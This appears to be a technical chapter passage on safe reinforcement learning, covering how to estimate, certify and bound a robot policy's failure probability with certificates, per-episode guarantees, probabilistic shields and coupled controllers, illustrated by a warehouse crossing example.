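Even without a network, it takes many runs to tell whether a policy meets a limit on its failure probability. "Careful" fails with probability 0.091, which meets a limit of 0.1, but it takes about 2,700 runs before the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on that probability typically falls below 0.1.

Fontanari and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations per state and used 99.5 per cent confidence intervals. By my calculation, a state counted as having a success probability above 0.99 if at most 22 runs failed, and below 0.99 if at least 58 failed. They treated the states in between as unclear and left them out of the error rates. These states made up less than 4.5 per cent of the total, but they are the closest to the 0.99 threshold, where a network is most likely to be wrong.

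The usual training objective, squared error, barely penalizes small overestimates of success probabilities near 1. Predicting 0.99 for a state with a true success probability of 0.98 adds only 0.0001 to the squared error, although the agent fails from that state twice as often as predicted.

Rare failures may not appear in the data at all. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, the probability of seeing no failure in 1,000 episodes is

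$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If the sampled experience contains no failures, no target in the sampled update is 0, and nothing in the data pulls the estimate below 1. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001 takes 2,995 episodes without a failure. A policy with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, passes this test only 22 per cent of the time. The episodes must also come from the policy and conditions being assessed, since a change in either can change the failure rate.

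Fontanari and colleagues used their network as a safety filter for the hopper. A fast controller ran until the predicted success probability at the next step fell below 0.99, and then a more cautious one took over. At the noise level used in training, the filter raised the average number of successes from 90.8 to 97.2 out of 100, still short of 99. With stronger noise, it raised the average from 83.1 to 91.0. They attribute the shortfall to the difference between the states in the training data and the states that the fast controller visits.

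The switching rule may also contribute, because it allows some new risk at every step, and this risk would accumulate even with a perfect value function. Suppose the robot keeps returning to states where success is almost certain, and each action of the fast controller lowers the average probability of success to 0.991. The filter accepts every such action, but after ten of them the probability of failure is about 8.6 per cent.

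### Certificates that bound the probability

We can avoid sampling error by proving that the failure probability is below a limit, without calculating the probability itself. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* uses the idea of a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove stability. Suppose a function L is never negative, and is 0 at the target, 1 on U and at most p at the starting state. If, from every living state, the average value of L after one step is no higher than its current value, then the failure probability is at most p.

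At the crossing with p = 0.1, let L be 0.1 at s. If the robot chooses "direct" with probability q, the average of L after one step is

$$0.2\,q + (1-q)(0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.105\,q.$$

This is at most 0.1 as long as q is at most 1/21, the same mixture that the linear program found. The inequality also allows waiting, which leaves L unchanged, so it does not guarantee arrival at the target. The paper assumes that every run ends. Its method learns L from samples, and the paper states that its guarantee holds only without approximation error.

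Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, strengthen the inequality so that it proves arrival too. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a continuous function V that is never negative and is at most 1 at every starting state. With a failure limit p > 0, it also has to satisfy

$$V(x) \ge \frac{1}{p} \quad \text{for } x \in U,$$

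$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[V(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x] \le V(x) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for } x \notin G \text{ with } V(x) \le \frac{1}{p},$$

for some fixed ε > 0. The success probability is then at least 1 − p from every starting state.

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. A gambler who starts with one pound, plays only fair or unfavourable games and can't go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten pounds. Similarly, V starts at 1 or less and tends to fall, so it reaches 1/p with probability at most p. If V never reaches 1/p, the process must reach G, because until then V falls by at least ε on average at each step and can't become negative.

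At the crossing, let V be 0 at the dock, 1 at s and k at u. For "careful", the inequality is 0.05k + 0.45 ≤ 1 − ε, which holds for any k below 11 if ε is small enough. This proves that the failure probability is at most 1/k, and the bound approaches the true value of 1/11 as k approaches 11. Waiting fails the test because it leaves V at 1, and the test requires V to decrease.

Žikelić and colleagues train one network as the policy and another as the certificate V, then check V over the whole state space. Because there are infinitely many states, the program tests a grid and requires V to fall by an extra margin at each grid point. The margin comes from limits on how fast the system, the policy and V can change between neighbouring points. If the check fails at a grid point, the program adds that point to the training data and tries again.

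Within a three-hour limit, the method proved success probabilities of at least 93.3 per cent for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1 per cent for a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for an obstacle-avoidance task. An earlier type of certificate, which deals with arrival first and safety only afterwards, gave 83.4 and 47.9 per cent on the first two tasks and failed on the third. When the policies had received only a fifth of the usual initial training and then stayed fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the policies, it found certificates for every task except the pendulum. A failed search doesn't show that a policy is unsafe, because the program may have missed a valid certificate.

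The check needs a known model, including the distribution of the noise and a limit on how fast the dynamics change. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points for a two-dimensional system and $10^{24}$ for the 12-dimensional drone race of Fontanari and colleagues. Their network can still give an estimate for the race because it needs only simulated runs. However, nobody has checked that estimate between the sampled states. A certificate that passes the full check covers every state in the model, including those that no run has visited, but the proof no longer applies to the robot if the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one.

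## Keeping the failure probability below a limit during learning

A certificate covers one fixed policy in a known model. A learner starts without a model and changes its policy as data come in, so for a while the robot drives under unchecked policies. Papers on safe learning give quite different guarantees for this period.

### Four promises

Take a limit of p = 0.05 and 1,000 training episodes, each of which ends at the dock or in a collision.

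| Promise | What it limits | Collisions it permits in training |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy is safe | the failure probability once training is over | any number |
| Every episode's policy is p-safe | the failure probability of each episode | up to 50 on average |
| Total violations stay bounded | the excess over the limit, added up over all episodes | up to 50 on average, plus the bound |
| No violation ever occurs | every single action | none, if "safe" means zero risk |

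Even with a limit on each episode's failure probability, the total harm grows with the number of episodes. If every episode has a failure probability of 0.05, a collision is more likely than not within 14 episodes. To expect only one collision in 1,000 episodes, the designer would need p = 0.001. No policy at the crossing has a success probability more than ten times its failure probability, so the robot would then deliver about 10 parcels in those 1,000 episodes and spend the other episodes waiting.

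In this literature a "violation" is usually the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, so a collision under a p-safe policy doesn't count as one. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) describes a learner that randomly draws a model that is plausible given the data so far, and plans with it. The sum of its violations stays bounded while it learns to earn nearly as much reward as possible. With p = 0.05 and a bound of 3, the designer could expect up to 53 collisions in 1,000 episodes and up to 50,003 in a million. If episodes with a failure probability below p count negatively in the sum, ten episodes without any risk cancel one with a failure probability of 0.55.

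*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) comes close to guaranteeing no violations. In each state only some actions are safe and the learner doesn't know which, but with high probability every episode's policy must use only safe ones. This rule applies to each action separately, so the learner has no risk allowance. If "safe" means that an action cannot cause a collision, the only safe action at the crossing is "wait".

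### What a failure costs the learner

In the terminal model, someone has to reset the system after every failure. Resetting a simulator is free, but resetting a warehouse robot means repairing or replacing it, and the owner may not be willing to pay for 50 expected failures. The data also end when the robot enters U, so the learner records the collision but never observes whether the robot could have driven on.

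Once the robot enters an absorbing unsafe state u, every later step is the same transition from u to u, and the learner observes no other state without outside help.

If the robot can leave U, the learner finds out how recovery works. In the non-absorbing version of the example, the learner observes u twice per collision on average and can use these observations to estimate the probability that staff get the robot to the dock, which is 1/2. But one run can now contain many violations. A learner could also do all its risky experiments in runs that have already failed, because a limit on the probability of ever entering U concerns only the first entry.

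A learner that gets only one run must also avoid states outside U from which it cannot return, such as a basement reached by a goods lift that only goes down. The robot is undamaged there, but it can learn nothing more about the ground floor. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore require ergodicity, meaning that whenever somebody recalls the agent, it must be able to return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. They prove that planning under the exact condition is NP-hard, so their algorithm searches a smaller set of policies, all of which satisfy the condition.

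Neither ergodicity nor p-safety implies the other. A policy that always takes the lift to the basement never collides, but it isn't ergodic. A robot that collides often but always returns to the crossing can be ergodic without being p-safe for any useful p.

### An algorithm that stays p-safe while it learns

Mazumdar and colleagues give the per-episode guarantee for the terminal model. Their algorithm starts from the linear program over expected visits but must use estimated transition probabilities. Each episode k goes as follows.

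1. For every living state x, action a and next state y, the learner divides the number of times a led from x to y by the number N of times it has used a in x. This gives the estimate $\hat P(y \mid x, a)$.
2. It puts a margin around each estimate:

$$\varepsilon(x,a,y) = \sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat P\,(1-\hat P)\,\Lambda}{N}} + \frac{14\,\Lambda}{3\,(N-1)}, \qquad \Lambda = \log\frac{2\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,K}{w},$$

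where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, K is the total number of episodes and w is a small number that the designer chooses. (Denominators below 1 count as 1.)

3. It looks for the best policy in the most favourable model that the margins permit. With $\hat\varepsilon(x,a)$ as the sum of the margins over all next states and $\hat\kappa$ as the estimated risk of entering U at the next step, it solves

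$$\max_{\tilde P,\, m}\ \sum_{x,a} m(x,a)\,\big[r(x,a) + \hat\varepsilon(x,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x,a} m(x,a)\,\big[\hat\kappa(x,a) + 3\,\hat\varepsilon(x,a)\big] \le p,$$

together with the usual balance conditions for the model $\tilde P$.

4. If this program has a solution, the robot follows the resulting policy until the episode ends. Otherwise it follows a safe baseline policy.
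5. The learner updates its counts, and the next episode begins in the same starting state.

The extra reward $\hat\varepsilon$ draws the robot towards actions it has rarely tried. The program multiplies two unknowns, the visits $m$ and the model $\tilde P$, so it is no longer linear. Mazumdar and colleagues replace this product with a single unknown, the expected number of moves from $x$ to $y$ under action $a$, which makes the problem a linear program again.

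Optimism helps the robot find rewards but can be dangerous, because the most favourable model may understate how often the robot reaches risky states. The tightened constraint compensates for this. At each step, the true risk of entering U exceeds the estimate by at most $\hat\varepsilon$. The model can also be wrong about where the robot goes next. Any two models within the margins differ by at most $2\hat\varepsilon$ in total, and a wrong prediction changes the later failure probability by at most 1. Together, the two errors add at most $3\hat\varepsilon$ per step.

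(A factor of 2 would be enough. An error in the estimated risk concerns unsafe next states, while an error in the later course of the run concerns living ones. Mazumdar and colleagues count all next states both times.)

With probability at least 1 − 2w, all margins hold in all K episodes, and every policy from the program is then p-safe. If a margin fails, the guarantee doesn't limit the failure probability. With p = w = 0.05, the guarantee therefore allows up to 150 expected failures in 1,000 episodes, 50 from the permitted risk and 100 from cases where a margin fails. Lowering w to 0.0005 reduces this bound to 51. In a problem as small as the crossing, this change increases the main part of each margin by only 17 per cent, because w appears inside a logarithm.

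### The baseline policy

At first the margins are so wide that the program has no solution, so the robot depends entirely on the baseline policy. Most work of this kind assumes that the designer already has one. Mazumdar and colleagues construct it from a known safe action in every proxy state, where a safe action has no chance of leading into U at the next step. In those states the robot takes the safe action with probability q and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other actions. If every run ends within $\mathcal{T}$ steps, it is enough to choose

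$$q \ge 1 - \frac{p}{\mathcal{T}}.$$

Even if every other action led straight into U, the risk would be at most 1 − q per step, and so at most p over the whole run.

With p = 0.05 and $\mathcal{T}$ = 5, the robot takes the safe action 99 per cent of the time and tries other actions the remaining 1 per cent to learn about them. If the designer only knows that runs end within 100 steps, and so sets $\mathcal{T}$ = 100, the robot tries other actions only 0.05 per cent of the time. A cautious guess for $\mathcal{T}$ therefore makes learning much slower.

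Outside the proxy set, the baseline policy can choose actions at random because no action there leads directly into U. Mazumdar and colleagues justify this with a lemma that, as printed, puts the failure probability outside the proxy set at or below that of every proxy state. The lemma is false if an aisle leads only to the most dangerous of several crossings. However, the construction only needs the failure probability in the aisle to be at most that of the riskiest proxy state, which is still true. In their simulation, a learner that was given the proxy states found a better policy than one that treated every living state as a proxy state.

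How long the robot relies on the baseline policy varies greatly with the slack, which is the limit minus the baseline policy's own failure probability. At the crossing without "wait", suppose the designer supplies "always careful" as the baseline policy, with w = 0.05. The crossing violates the assumption that every run ends within a fixed time, but one can still calculate when the tightened program first has a solution. After 1,000 uses of "careful", the margin around its collision risk of 0.05 is still about 0.106.

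| Limit p | Slack | Episodes before the program has a solution | Expected collisions until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.059 | about 520,000 | about 47,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | about 26 million | about 2.4 million |

The per-episode guarantee holds in every one of these episodes. With the factor of 2 in the constraint, the last row would need about 11 million episodes. The margins have to hold in the worst case, so a learner that relied on its estimates would start much sooner, but without the guarantee.

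*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) proves a bound on the reward lost to such a waiting period. In its simplest setting, each episode has a single decision, and the loss is measured against the best safe policy over K episodes. The episodes under the baseline policy add a term that grows like log K, and the others add one that grows roughly like √K. If training gets a thousand times longer, √K grows by a factor of 32, while the logarithmic term typically less than doubles. In the long run the baseline policy therefore accounts for only a small share of the loss. But its term is also inversely proportional to the square of the slack, so it is 42 times as large for the limit of 0.1 as for 0.15.

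### Does the baseline policy assume the answer?

In the version by Mazumdar and colleagues, the designer has to know the three sets, a bound on the length of every run, and one action in each proxy state that cannot lead into U. A robot that takes this action in every proxy state never enters U. Since every run ends in G or U within $\mathcal{T}$ steps, it must end in G. The designer therefore has a policy with a success probability of 1 and a failure probability of 0 before learning begins.

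The learner now only has to learn how to earn more reward by taking some of the permitted risk. The gain can be large, for instance if the safe actions lead along a very long detour. But this learning makes the robot less safe than it could be, in a controlled way, rather than teaching it how to be safe.

The assumptions that a safe action is known and that every run has bounded length can also conflict. For many robots the obvious safe action is to stop, and a designer can know that stopping is safe without knowing anything about the traffic at the crossing. But a robot that can stop can wait forever, so the length of a run has no bound. A limited battery restores the bound, but if a flat battery belongs to the unsafe set U, waiting is no longer safe on the last unit of charge. If it belongs to the target set G, the robot can "reach the target" by standing at the crossing until the power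 runs out, and only the reward can discourage that.

Data alone cannot establish that an action has zero risk. After 1,000 uses without a collision, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the risk per use is still about 0.003. The designer has to establish zero risk through engineering, such as a brake test or a physical barrier.

The algorithm would need even more information to handle unsafe states that the robot can leave. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that Wisniewski and Bujorianu's earlier formulation, which assumes a known model, uses a second occupation measure because the process can leave the unsafe set U and still visit the target. With that formulation, a learner would also have to estimate how the process moves inside U, and it could collect those data only by entering U.

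### Shields and a budget that has to be shared out

If the designer knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but not the rewards, the robot can explore using a shield, a program that restricts its actions. A classical shield permits only actions after which the robot can still avoid U forever with certainty. At the crossing, it blocks "direct" and "careful", so the robot can only wait.

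A shield can be relaxed to permit actions with a small risk, but it then has to take account of the risk that the robot has already run. Suppose the limit is 0.06 and the shield permits any action that would keep the failure probability within 0.06 if the robot waited for ever afterwards. The action "careful" has a failure probability of 0.05, so the shield permits it. The shield also permits it on every later attempt, so a robot that keeps trying has a failure probability of 0.091, which is above the limit.

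*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a safety level to the state. This number is the failure probability still permitted from that point on, and it starts at the limit p. With each action, the agent also chooses a safety level for every possible next state. The expected value of these levels must be at most the current level, and each one must be at least the lowest failure probability achievable from its state.

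Take the crossing with "wait" and p = 0.05. After "careful", the robot is at the dock, where it needs a level of 0, in a collision, where the level has to be 1, or still at the crossing with some level ℓ. The rule requires

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 1 + 0.45\,\ell \le 0.05,$$

so ℓ = 0. The robot gets one attempt and then has to wait for ever, which is exactly the optimal policy for this limit. With p = 0.08, the level falls to 0.067 after one attempt and to 0.037 after two. That is less than the 0.05 that a third attempt costs, so the robot may make it only with probability 0.74.

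Without "wait" and with p = 0.1, the level rises instead, from 0.1 to 0.111, 0.136, 0.191 and 0.313, because the runs that have already reached the dock leave their share of the budget to the others. After four attempts the robot is allowed to drive straight over, at a risk of 0.2. Anyone walking past then faces twice the limit, because p applies to the failure probability of the whole episode, calculated at its start.

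Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the state and its level has a failure probability of at most p, however little it has learned. Any standard algorithm can therefore train behind the shield and keep the failure probability within the limit, even while it explores. The best policy behind the shield performs nearly as well as the best safe policy overall, provided the calculated minimum risks are accurate.

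Ordinary value iteration approaches those minimum risks from below, so stopping it early would underestimate them and make the shield too permissive. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use variants that give an upper bound. The shield adds complexity even when the model is small, because the agent has to choose a continuous level for every possible next state.

Once a robot enters U, the shield no longer restricts its actions, even if the robot can leave U. The level in an unsafe state is 1, so the agent can announce 1 for every later state, and the shield then permits every action.

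A shield could also work with agents that announce nothing. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a shield can't both be safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe (a property called maximal permissiveness). In the paper's counterexample, the limit on the failure probability is 0.5, and the process moves to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, one action leads to failure and the other does not. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the states is safe, but one that takes it in both always fails.

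Suppose the process has reached the first state and the agent picks the dangerous action. The shield should allow the action if the agent would have acted safely in the other state, and block it otherwise. But the shield observes only the run that happened, and the failure probability also depends on what the agent would have done in other runs.

The safety level avoids the problem by making the agent commit to levels before the random outcome is known. These levels must average at most 0.5, such as 1 for the first state and 0 for the second. The agent can do this because it trains behind the shield and learns to use the levels. The method doesn't work for a shield around a finished controller that wasn't built to use them.

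For that case, Heck and colleagues compare several designs. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible on the branches the shield isn't checking. In their experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as unsafely as possible on those branches, so it is safe, but it permitted only the actions that a classical shield permits.

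Shields that Heck and colleagues call saturated lie between these. A saturated shield is safe, but permitting any additional policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield permits the dangerous action in the first state and another permits it in the second, so the designer has to choose between them. Heck and colleagues have no method that produces a saturated shield directly. Instead, they start from a safe shield and extend it with histories taken from a log or recorded while the agent is running, keeping it safe at every stage. The resulting shields permitted significantly more than the other safe ones, but they can require many histories. A version that ignores how the agent got to its current state needs fewer.

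### Learning which action is safe

A learner without a known model or a known safe action must risk failures to find out which actions are safe. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, use two controllers that act at the same time. The regular controller keeps the average cost of the task low. The emergency controller keeps the process outside U for as long as possible, under the assumption that the regular controller always picks the worst action for safety.

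The emergency controller maximises the rate of survival, the same eigenvalue that Jang and colleagues use to rate policies. After each step, it moves its estimate for the current state and pair of actions towards 0 if the next state is unsafe, and otherwise towards the next state's estimated value divided by a scaling number. The scaling number is the current estimate for one fixed state and pair of actions, and it approaches the best achievable eigenvalue during learning. The regular controller learns more slowly and estimates costs as if the process were certain to survive. Its costs therefore leave out the risk of an action, so safety depends on the emergency controller alone.

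If some emergency action keeps the process out of U whatever the regular controller does, the exact limit of the learning process is a policy that never fails. The learner doesn't have to know this action beforehand, whereas the algorithm by Mazumdar and colleagues requires this knowledge. But Lin and colleagues state explicitly that the guarantee covers only the limit policy, not exploration during training or the policy after any finite amount of it.

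The test environment for the method is a five-by-five grid with three unsafe cells between the start and the goal. The regular controller picks a direction, and the emergency controller picks "Normal" or "Shield". Under Normal, the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips another way or stays put. Under Shield, that probability is 0.6, but any move into an unsafe cell leaves the agent where it was.

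The other test simplifies a driving task from Safety Gymnasium to 169 safe states and one unsafe state, again with a Shield mode that stays clear of hazards. Training took 150,000 steps on the grid and 300,000 in the driving task, with 100 random seeds for each. Lin and colleagues then switched exploration off and calculated the probabilities of failing and of reaching the goal within 60 decisions. Their policies had a failure probability of exactly zero and reached the goal with substantial probability in both tasks. Two comparison methods, RCRL and RESPO, had the same actions available but failed often and reached the goal less often.

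Shield is designed so that it cannot enter an unsafe state, which makes the zero failures less surprising. The experiments show that the method learns to select Shield where it is needed, which the other methods did not do reliably. The experiments don't show how well the method would work where every action carries some risk, as at the crossing without "wait". The driving task also violates the theorem's assumption that the process can get from any safe state to any other, so the theorem doesn't cover the good result there.

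Lin and colleagues interrupt training at intervals and evaluate the current policy without exploration, so their training curves don't show how many failures occurred during the exploratory steps. For the grid, their settings imply a minimum failure risk on each step taken beside an unsafe cell. At each step the emergency controller picks a mode at random with probability 0.1, so it selects Normal with probability at least 0.05. Under Normal, an agent next to an unsafe cell enters it with probability at least 0.05, whichever direction it chose. Each such step therefore carries a risk of at least 0.0025, and this minimum doesn't shrink as the policy improves. Every route to the goal passes an unsafe cell. If the agent spent a tenth of its 150,000 steps beside one, it would enter U at least 37 times on average.

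A learner can limit its failures by never repeating a mistake. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies constraints that must hold with probability one. Under such a constraint, a single failure proves that an action is unacceptable in the state where it was taken, so the learner doesn't need to estimate how risky the action is. It can rule the action out in that state for good, and if a state has no actions left, it can treat the state itself as unsafe.

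If the learner rules out the last action after every failure, the number of failures can't exceed the number of state-action pairs, however long training lasts. At the crossing, the robot would collide at most twice, once with "direct" and once with "careful". Unlike a limit per episode or a bound on the total excess, this rule caps the number of actual collisions. But after the second collision, the robot waits forever. If it can't wait, the crossing becomes a state to avoid, and the robot can deliver parcels only if another route leads to the dock.
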